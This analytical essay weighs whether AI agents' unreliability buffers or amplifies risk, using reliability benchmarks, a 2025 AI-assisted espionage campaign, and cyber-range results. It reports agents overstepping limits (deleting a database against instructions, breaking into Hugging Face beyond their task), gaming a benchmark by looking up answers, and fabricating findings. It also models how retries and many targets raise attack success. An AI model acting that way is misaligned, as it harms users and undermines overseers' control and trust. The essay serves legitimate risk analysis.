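# Does the unreliability of AI agents lower or raise the risk from autonomous AI?

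## What agent unreliability is and how it could lower or raise risk

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. Companies use agents to write and run code, handle customers' requests and manage records. Agents still make basic errors, and the longer a task runs, the more likely it is that an error spoils it. Some people think this unreliability limits the harm agents can do, because a harmful plan with many steps fails for the same reasons that a useful one does. Others think it is itself a danger, because unreliable agents cause accidents and people supervise them badly. The disagreement matters because developers are working to make agents more reliable, which would raise risk on the first view and lower it on the second.

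### Terms

An agent's capability is what it can do at least some of the time, while its reliability is how consistently and predictably it does it, and how well its failures stay contained. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering. Consistency means the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Robustness means it keeps working when a tool times out or a user rephrases the request. Predictability means its stated confidence tracks its real chance of success. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means its failures cause limited damage.

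None of these follows from a good average score. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of a set of tasks. One always succeeds on the same 60% and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task. A benchmark that reports only the average gives them the same score. But a user can learn which tasks not to give the consistent agent, and has no way of doing that with the inconsistent one. A criminal user can likewise build a plan around the tasks the consistent agent always completes.

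AI capability is often measured by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another is given). Task length is the time a skilled human needs. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, set out this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent with a two-hour horizon fails half of two-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on to complete them. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%.

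Accidental harm is harm that neither the agent nor its user was aiming at. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. Deliberate harm is pursued on purpose, either by a person using the agent (misuse) or by the agent itself (misaligned action). Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers or users did not intend. An agent causes harm "on purpose" if its actions steadily advance the harmful result, which doesn't imply that it has experiences or a will. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish an ordinary assignment is a borderline case, because the break-in was deliberate but nobody wanted the damage.

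The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of evidence by more than 100 experts, divides the field differently, separating malicious use from malfunctions. Its malfunctions include both everyday failures, such as flawed code, and "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This is a sensible way to sort causes, but it groups together problems that reliability affects in opposite ways. A more reliable agent writes less flawed code, but if it is misaligned, greater reliability also makes it better at pursuing its misaligned goals.

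### Why long tasks fail

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, presents this exponential decline as the textbook model.

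Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the minutes a human would need, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 99% time horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

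Real agents depart from this simple formula. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of more than 3,100 agent runs by the researchers who built the long-task benchmark HORIZON, reports that early planning mistakes carry through into later actions and that agents increasingly forget earlier constraints as they have more to keep track of. On that evidence, the error rate could rise during a task. Agents also notice and fix some of their mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

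A well-designed system can also make fewer errors than the model it is built on, and so do better than the formula predicts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves stacked disks between three pegs. With twenty disks it takes just over a million moves, and a model that errs on 1% of moves should go wrong after about a hundred. They gave each move to a separate call of the model and drew answers until one led its rivals by a set number of votes. If the right answer comes up 99% of the time and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million. Their system, which used fairly small models, completed the puzzle without an error. However, they took the division into steps as given, and voting suits a puzzle with fixed rules better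 than it suits most real work.

Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on. If that is right, agents would succeed more often on very long tasks than the half-life suggests, and less often on short ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the usual data cannot establish whether the rate falls. If some tasks are easier than others of the same length, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the easy ones, so the failure rate will appear to fall even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Using METR's older set of such runs, Zhao found evidence against a flat or falling failure rate for five leading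 models, but only under assumptions that the data cannot test. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained its human task times. The 37% and the 90% therefore help explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks, but they are poor estimates of the odds that any particular plan of several hundred steps will succeed.

### The buffer argument

The buffer argument is the claim that unreliability lowers risk. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

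1. The worst harms, such as an AI system escaping human control or a large cyberattack without human operators, require long sequences of steps, nearly all of which must go right.
2. An agent's chance of completing a sequence shrinks fast with length, so an agent that can perform each step separately will usually fail at the whole.
3. Attacks meet resistance. A defender does not offer clean feedback or free second attempts, and a clumsy step can expose the plan.
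4. Serious attempts therefore mostly fail, and the failures alert people while the damage is still small.

Bengio and colleagues support the opening premises. They write that loss of control would probably require agents to carry out complex plans over extended periods. In the evidence they reviewed, all published before December 2025, agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of progress and adapted badly to obstacles. Passages from their chapter on cyberattacks, quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, say that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI systems cannot reliably execute long attack sequences. If they are right, a developer can make an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it could not carry out the harm even if it tried. Unreliability could also lower risk by producing warning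 shots, which are visible failures or failed attacks that reveal a danger before a worse event.

The argument is sound if attempts are few and unassisted. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt who can retry without penalty has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen independent attempts. The cyber evidence also concerns attacks without human help. TechInformed describes agents that lose track of where they are in an operation and cannot recover from simple errors unless a person steps in, which a criminal operating the agent could do. The argument also doesn't establish how long the protection will last, since it depends on a measured weakness that developers have strong commercial reasons to fix.

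### The hazard argument

The hazard argument is the claim that unreliability raises risk. Its premises concern ordinary work, with no attacker in sight.

1. An accident needs only one bad action by an agent that has access to something valuable. Length gives no protection, because a longer task contains more occasions for the bad action.
2. Agents act with little review, so people often cannot step in before the damage occurs.
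3. Agents frequently give no sign that anything has gone wrong.
4. An agent that usually succeeds wins wider access and lighter checking, so its remaining failures fall where they cost most.

In the buffer argument, compounding errors help defenders, but they also put users at risk. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Most errors are harmless, but if one in a hundred destroys something, about 1% of such tasks end in an accident.

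Bengio and colleagues state that agents' autonomy makes it harder for humans to intervene before failures cause harm. The safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also provides direct evidence of silent failure. It found 65 unsafe actions in records of agents' work. All were unnecessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. Agents did real damage in some tasks that were counted as solved. These percentages are shares of the unsafe actions, not of all tasks, so they are better evidence of what accidents look like than of how common they are.

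It is doubtful whether people relax their control over agents faster than the agents improve. A cautious company could keep a mediocre agent away from anything it might break, and then its unreliability would do little more than waste time. Bengio and colleagues name the three things such a company would control: how critical the surrounding system is, what the agent can access, and what it has permission to do. They also warn that companies may face pressure to cut back on these limits when safeguards are costly or slow to develop.

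### A simple model of expected harm

The two arguments do not contradict each other. One is about attempts to do harm and the other about mistakes, and both can be true of the same agent on the same day. To compare them one needs a common unit. Rabanser and colleagues measure the safety of an agent by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, a formula from classical risk analysis. The same idea, applied once to accidents and once to deliberate harm, gives:

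**Expected harm = N × (a × s + m × c × S)**

N is the number of tasks that people delegate to agents. The accident rate per task is a, and the harm of one accident is s. The rate of deliberate attempts per task, by a user or a misaligned agent, is m. The chance that an attempt succeeds is c, and the harm of one success is S.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an accident does 1 unit of harm (s = 1), a successful deliberate attack does 1,000 units (S = 1,000), and one task in 10,000 involves an attempted attack.

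| Invented scenario | N | a | c | Accidental harm | Deliberate harm | Total | Total if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| More reliable agent, same use | 1,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 1 | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| More reliable agent, ten times the use | 10,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 10 | 600 | 610 | 10 |

Fewer errors per step lower a, and they raise c because errors compound over a long attack. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% cuts accidents roughly tenfold if the share of errors that are destructive stays the same. It also raises the success rate of a 300-step attack from about 5% to about 74%, assuming independent steps. The table uses 60% instead to leave a little room for defenders to adapt.

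With these figures, greater reliability quadruples total harm, and if use also grows tenfold, total harm rises fortyfold. But if nobody ever attempts deliberate harm, better agents cut the total from 10 to 1, and a tenfold rise in use brings it back to 10. With use held steady, reliability starts to do more harm than good once attempts are more common than about one task in 61,000. If use grows tenfold, accidents do as much harm as before, so any rate of attempts above zero makes the more reliable agent more harmful overall. Severity matters as much. If S is 10 instead of 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the more reliable agent lowers the total from about 10 to 1.6. Whether reliability raises or lowers total harm therefore depends on m, S and how use responds, none of which can be determined from reliability alone.

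Use of agents would probably rise with their reliability. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect unreliability to remain a barrier to deployment. They estimate that it would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work at a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that crossed such a threshold would presumably get far more work, and more sensitive work, which would raise both N and s.

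The model does not count benefits, although ten times the use would bring benefits too. In the model, failed attacks do no harm and teach nobody anything, so warning shots have no effect unless today's failures can lower tomorrow's m or c. The model also treats m as fixed, but dependable agents might attract more people with bad intentions, and the training that makes agents dependable might or might not make misaligned action rarer. Averages also hide rare disasters, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

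There is evidence on each term, but its quality varies widely. The 2025 espionage campaign, in which the AI's mistakes slowed the attackers, bears on c, as do the risk reports in which the AI developer Anthropic relies partly on what its models cannot do. Simulated and real warning shots bear on whether a low c today leads to a lower m or c later. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) bears on m by testing whether failures look like random error or like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. So does the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that went beyond their task. A coding agent's accident with the database of the company PocketOS gives a concrete value for s. Studies of people supervising coding agents and driver-assistance systems show how a and s change as users relax, and METR's time horizons give some idea of how fast a and c could change.

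## How unreliable agents are: the Princeton measurements

How much protection unreliability gives and how many accidents it causes depend on how unreliable agents are and how quickly they improve. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured both by testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes, rose steeply over that period, while reliability rose only a little. Recent agents judge their overall chance of success better and break fewer rules, but they still often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next.

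### The tests

The study used two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that people answer correctly more than 90% of the time, but that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. The researchers used 165 of its tasks, and an agent passes one only if its answer matches the known answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer, changing bookings and issuing refunds. It passes if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

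Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers switched off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output. To vary the conditions, they then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite every instruction in five ways that kept its meaning but imitated how people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agents' tool calls at a rate of 20%.

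The fault test was milder than that rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent would therefore have to handle an error on only about 2% of calls.

### How the study scores an agent

The main measure of consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task, then:

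**Outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks**

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8, so the task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five score 0.04, while five successes or five failures score 1. The overall consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions and costs are from run to run.

An agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent on it, so a high consistency score doesn't imply a capable agent. In the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent that answered 73.3% correctly. Chance also inflates the measure slightly. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average about 0.2 over five runs, since on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same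 outcome by luck.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that presents the results, includes a correction to this measure. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as three. Figures from the early version of the study therefore make agents look less consistent than they were.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether those ratings match its success rate. For example, a well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination measures whether the agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it completed than to those it failed. A discrimination score of 1 means the ratings separate successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

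Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a ceiling of 1. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. For safety, GPT-4o checked the records of each agent's work for broken rules. On τ-bench, it looked for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, failure to verify a customer's identity, and giving in to customers who wanted an exception to company policy.

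### Results

Two OpenAI models show how unevenly the measures improve. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 on GAIA | GPT-5.5 on GAIA | GPT-5.2 on τ-bench | GPT-5.5 on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
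| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| No rule broken | 100% | 99% | 95% | 94% |

The τ-bench columns come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled and reliability rose by 0.07. About four fifths of that rise came from robustness, while outcome consistency barely changed. Princeton University describes the trend less favorably, saying that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. It may be comparing GPT-5.5 with a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons for longer before answering, which was also tested in the study.

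An outcome consistency of 0.60 is low. With five runs per task, it means that GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 42% and 62% of the GAIA tasks, depending on how evenly successes and failures were split. Larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action each time but took them in a different order.

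Inconsistency hurts an ordinary user more than an attacker who can retry. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. An attacker who needs only one success, and for whom failures have no consequences, has a 99.97% chance of getting it within five attempts. A company using the agent to serve five customers needs all five attempts to succeed, and the chance of that is 33%. Low consistency therefore supports the buffer argument only where a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker.

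Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved as much, and on GAIA it has worsened in some of the newest models. Averaged over both benchmarks, the discrimination scores Princeton University measured range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, which completes 80% of its tasks, has the lowest score.

Suppose a supervisor has 100 finished tasks, 20 of which went wrong, and time to check 20. If the agent's confidence ratings separated successes from failures perfectly, checking the 20 lowest-rated tasks would catch every failure. If the ratings were no better than chance, it would catch about four. An agent with a discrimination score of 0.54 is much closer to the second result, even if it estimates its average success rate correctly. This supports the hazard argument, because supervisors handle unpredictable failures worst. They can't keep the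 agent away from the tasks it will fail or identify the failures afterwards, so they must check everything or let some failures through.

Most agents handle technical faults and changed data formats well, though the fault test was mild, which probably helped. They handle reworded instructions less well. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy after rewording ranges from 76% to 96% of ordinary accuracy. The losses were larger on GAIA, where reading a question slightly differently can lead an agent to a different web search and then to errors in the rest of the task. The airline tools in τ-bench leave agents fewer ways to go wrong.

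Recent models break rules much less often than earlier ones, although GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench cases, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96. For the hazard argument, this score matters less than the share of violations that are severe. An average severity of 0.6 is possible only if at least a fifth of the cases with a violation included one of high severity.

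The researchers left value alignment out of their narrow definition of safety, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent." Their own tests show how this could happen. Some agents went straight to websites that host GAIA's answers, and the researchers had to block those sites before the final runs. An agent that looked up every answer would have scored well on accuracy and consistency. In the model of expected harm, the study gives evidence about the accident rate and some evidence about whether a deliberate attempt would succeed, but none about how often an agent would make one.

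### Does unreliability hold back deployment?

In the essay accompanying the study, Rabanser and colleagues argue that unreliability will keep slowing the spread of agents unless developers work on it directly. Their threshold for high-stakes work is 99.9% to 99.999%. The most accurate agent in the study fails one task in five, which is 200 times the failure rate allowed at 99.9%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach the threshold. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They also suggest that unreliability is one reason agents have changed the economy only gradually despite their high benchmark scores.

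If they are right, slow gains in reliability limit both kinds of harm. Companies would give agents fewer tasks and less access, which would mean fewer accidents and fewer chances for a misaligned agent to do harm. This protection depends on people's caution, whereas the buffer argument relies on harmful plans breaking down.

However, organisations sometimes release agents before they are reliable. The paper's opening examples are the Replit assistant that deleted a database, OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Coding assistants have spread widely despite their errors, and Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to people reviewing the output before it takes effect. Unreliability therefore seems to limit unattended work more than the use of agents in general, and its effect on assisted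 work depends on how carefully people review.

The essay gives three reasons why its authors could be wrong.

1. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. They settled the list before running the experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it.
2. Reliability might stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough. A user might accept an agent that fails 1% of the time even if the failures are completely unpredictable. They disagree where the stakes are high.
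3. Progress that is slower than the progress in accuracy is not necessarily slow. On the data they had at the time, from 14 models, a straight-line projection reached 100% reliability in three years. They reject the straight line because they expect the last failures to be the hardest to remove.

The last of these is the most serious, because how small the gains look depends partly on the scale. The least reliable agent in the current results scores 0.69 and the most reliable 0.87, so the better one falls less than half as far short of a perfect score. The average also includes measures with little room to rise, such as fault handling, where even the least accurate agent has a perfect score. The case for slow progress is stronger for outcome consistency alone, which is 0.80 for the least accurate agent and 0.85 for the most accurate. Other measures, such as METR's time horizons, have risen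 much faster.

### Limits of the evidence

The study's two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, cover only a small part of the work that people give to agents, and the difference between them shows how much results depend on the task. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. In the same team's work on *HAL*, Princeton University's general leaderboard for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on a benchmark called CORE-Bench when the researchers replaced their own scaffold with one that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Better scaffolds might make agents more reliable than the study found.

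The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can misread a record or miss a violation. Such errors matter more on τ-bench because it has only 26 tasks. With five runs each, 6.4% is about eight runs, so two or three misjudged records would change the rate noticeably. Switching off randomness may have had the opposite effect to a poor scaffold, since agents sometimes need some randomness to reach their best accuracy, and that randomness would make them less consistent.

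The tasks were also short, with limits of ten minutes per GAIA task and five per τ-bench task, whereas the buffer argument is about plans that take hours or days. Agents that are inconsistent over five minutes will probably be more so over five hours, but a longer task also gives them time to notice and fix mistakes, and the study did not test which effect is larger. It also did not include anyone working against the agents. Good recovery from a random timeout is weak evidence that an agent could recover after a defender had noticed it and begun to shut it out.

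## An attack slowed by the AI's mistakes: the espionage campaign of 2025

The Princeton tests included random faults but no opponents. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against companies and government agencies. The agent's frequent mistakes slowed the attackers but did not stop them. Newer models have since completed long simulated attacks without human help, so such mistakes protect people less than they did in 2025.

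### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for separate copies of Claude. They also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. People decided when to move from studying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take.

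Two examples in Anthropic's full report show how little time the human work took. Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. Claude later spent two to six hours collecting and sorting data, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes. Even if the person took the longest time in each range and Claude took the shortest, the person accounted for only about a seventh of the combined time.

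### What Claude got wrong

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

If people really spent only minutes on each stage, they must have checked the AI's work quickly. That is plausible, because trying a login shows whether it works. Checking is much harder for a supervisor who has only an agent's confidence ratings, as the Princeton results showed. Errors delay a plan less when a simple test reveals them than when they stay hidden.

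Human checks also shorten the sequence of steps that the agent must get right without help. In the model of expected harm, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 300-step attack about 5% of the time. An attacker who discovers failures only at the end would need about 20 attempts on average, or some 6,100 steps. If a person instead checks the results after every 50 steps and has the agent redo any stretch that went wrong, each stretch succeeds about 60% of the time. The attack then takes about 500 steps and ten checks on average, which is about a twelfth as many steps. This assumes that the person catches every error and that the agent can repeat a stretch without alerting the target.

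The buffer argument is therefore much weaker when a person uses an agent than when the agent works alone. Claude's errors kept people involved, which probably limited how many organisations the group could attack at once. The errors may also have protected some targets, but Anthropic does not explain why most of the intrusions failed. Good defences or Anthropic's own intervention could explain many of the failures.

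According to the buffer argument, failed attempts will also alert people while the damage is still small. Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because of the sustained activity on its service. The company then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. By then, the group had already stolen data.

### Doubts about how much Claude did alone

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would help others recognise the attack. Dan Tentler, founder of the Phobos Group, did not believe that the attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else can. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*,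 a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers had found that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old tools did.

Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favour.

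The objection about motives does not show that the 80 to 90% figure is wrong, but the lack of published evidence is a serious problem. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, and it could not see work the attackers did elsewhere. A day after publishing its announcement, it also had to correct a claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

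Even if the figure is accurate, it measures the amount of work, not its importance. Choosing the targets, building the software and deciding when to break in could take a tenth of the effort but most of the skill. If the doubters are right, Claude was less capable of working alone than Anthropic believed, and the buffer against fully autonomous attacks was stronger. Either way, the attackers used an unreliable agent and still got into some of their targets.

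### What happened to the limit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has since measured how far agents can get without human help in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for a later version of the model. In December, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy.

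| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | – |
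| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | – |

The rise from 3 to 6 completed attacks in ten attempts shows how compounding errors can work in an attacker's favour. If all 32 steps must succeed and each does so independently, a completion rate of 30% implies that the agent gets each step right 96.3% of the time, and a rate of 60% implies 98.4%. Cutting the errors per step by a little more than half would double the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts, however, luck could explain part of the difference between the two checkpoints. A model with a true completion rate of 45% would have about a one-in-four chance of completing three or fewer, and about the same chance of completing six or more.

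Reliability also depends on how much computing an attacker uses. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that introduced the range, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

The Last Ones is much easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. The agent starts with access to the network, which contains known weaknesses. The network has no defenders and lacks common security tools, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

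Zero Energy removes some of these advantages. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. The range has stronger access controls and automated security software. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure problem cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra.

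This is strong evidence that the limit of 2025 has weakened, but the tests still favoured the attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The researchers had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and turned off some standard Windows protections. A configuration error also let the models start with more access than AISI intended. Most importantly for the buffer argument, no person or AI system responded to the attack as it happened.

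However, AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. The perfect record may also overstate the model's reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would win twelve times out of twelve about 5% of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on a different set of end-to-end attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

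Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 when they judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks. That judgement is now out of date for small, unmonitored networks, but it may still hold where defenders respond. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

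### Cheap attempts and exposed attempts

A success rate of 30% is much less of a handicap for an attacker who can try again. The chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. With a 60% success rate, it would be about 99%.

Attempts on a simulated network are also cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's figures for a full-length run on one of its simulated networks. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a model at the lowest price had a 1% chance of completing an attack on each run, 69 independent attempts would give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost about $82, less than one run with Opus.

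The 1% figure is invented. Retrying helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, and if it lacked a skill that the attack required, a hundred more attempts would probably have failed too. Retrying also helps less when failures depend on the target. If an agent can always break into 30% of networks and never into the rest, five attempts on one network have the same 30% chance of success as one attempt.

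An attacker with many acceptable targets can make up for a low success rate by attacking all of them. If the "handful" of successes in the 2025 campaign was four out of 30, the success rate was about 13%. At that rate, an attacker has about a 99% chance of getting into at least one of 30 targets, assuming the attempts are independent. A high failure rate therefore matters less to a group that wants intelligence from any of several large companies than to one that needs to get into a particular company.

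Unreliability protects more when a failure exposes the attacker. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the defender to shut the attacker out. After each attempt, the chance that the attacker has failed but can try again is r = (1 − s)(1 − d). The chance of success within five attempts is then:

**s × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴)**

| Success rate per attempt (s) | Failures never noticed (d = 0) | One failure in ten ends the attack | Half of failures end the attack | First failure ends the attack (d = 1) |
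|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| 30% | 83% | 73% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 99% | 93% | 75% | 60% |

An agent with a 60% success rate is twice as dangerous as one with 30% if the first failure ends the attack, but only slightly more dangerous if failures go unnoticed. So unreliability protects well-monitored targets most, and those targets also lose the most protection when agents improve. Catching failures helps less against a reliable agent because it fails less often. Defenders can make up for this by interrupting attacks that are going well, which the formula leaves out.

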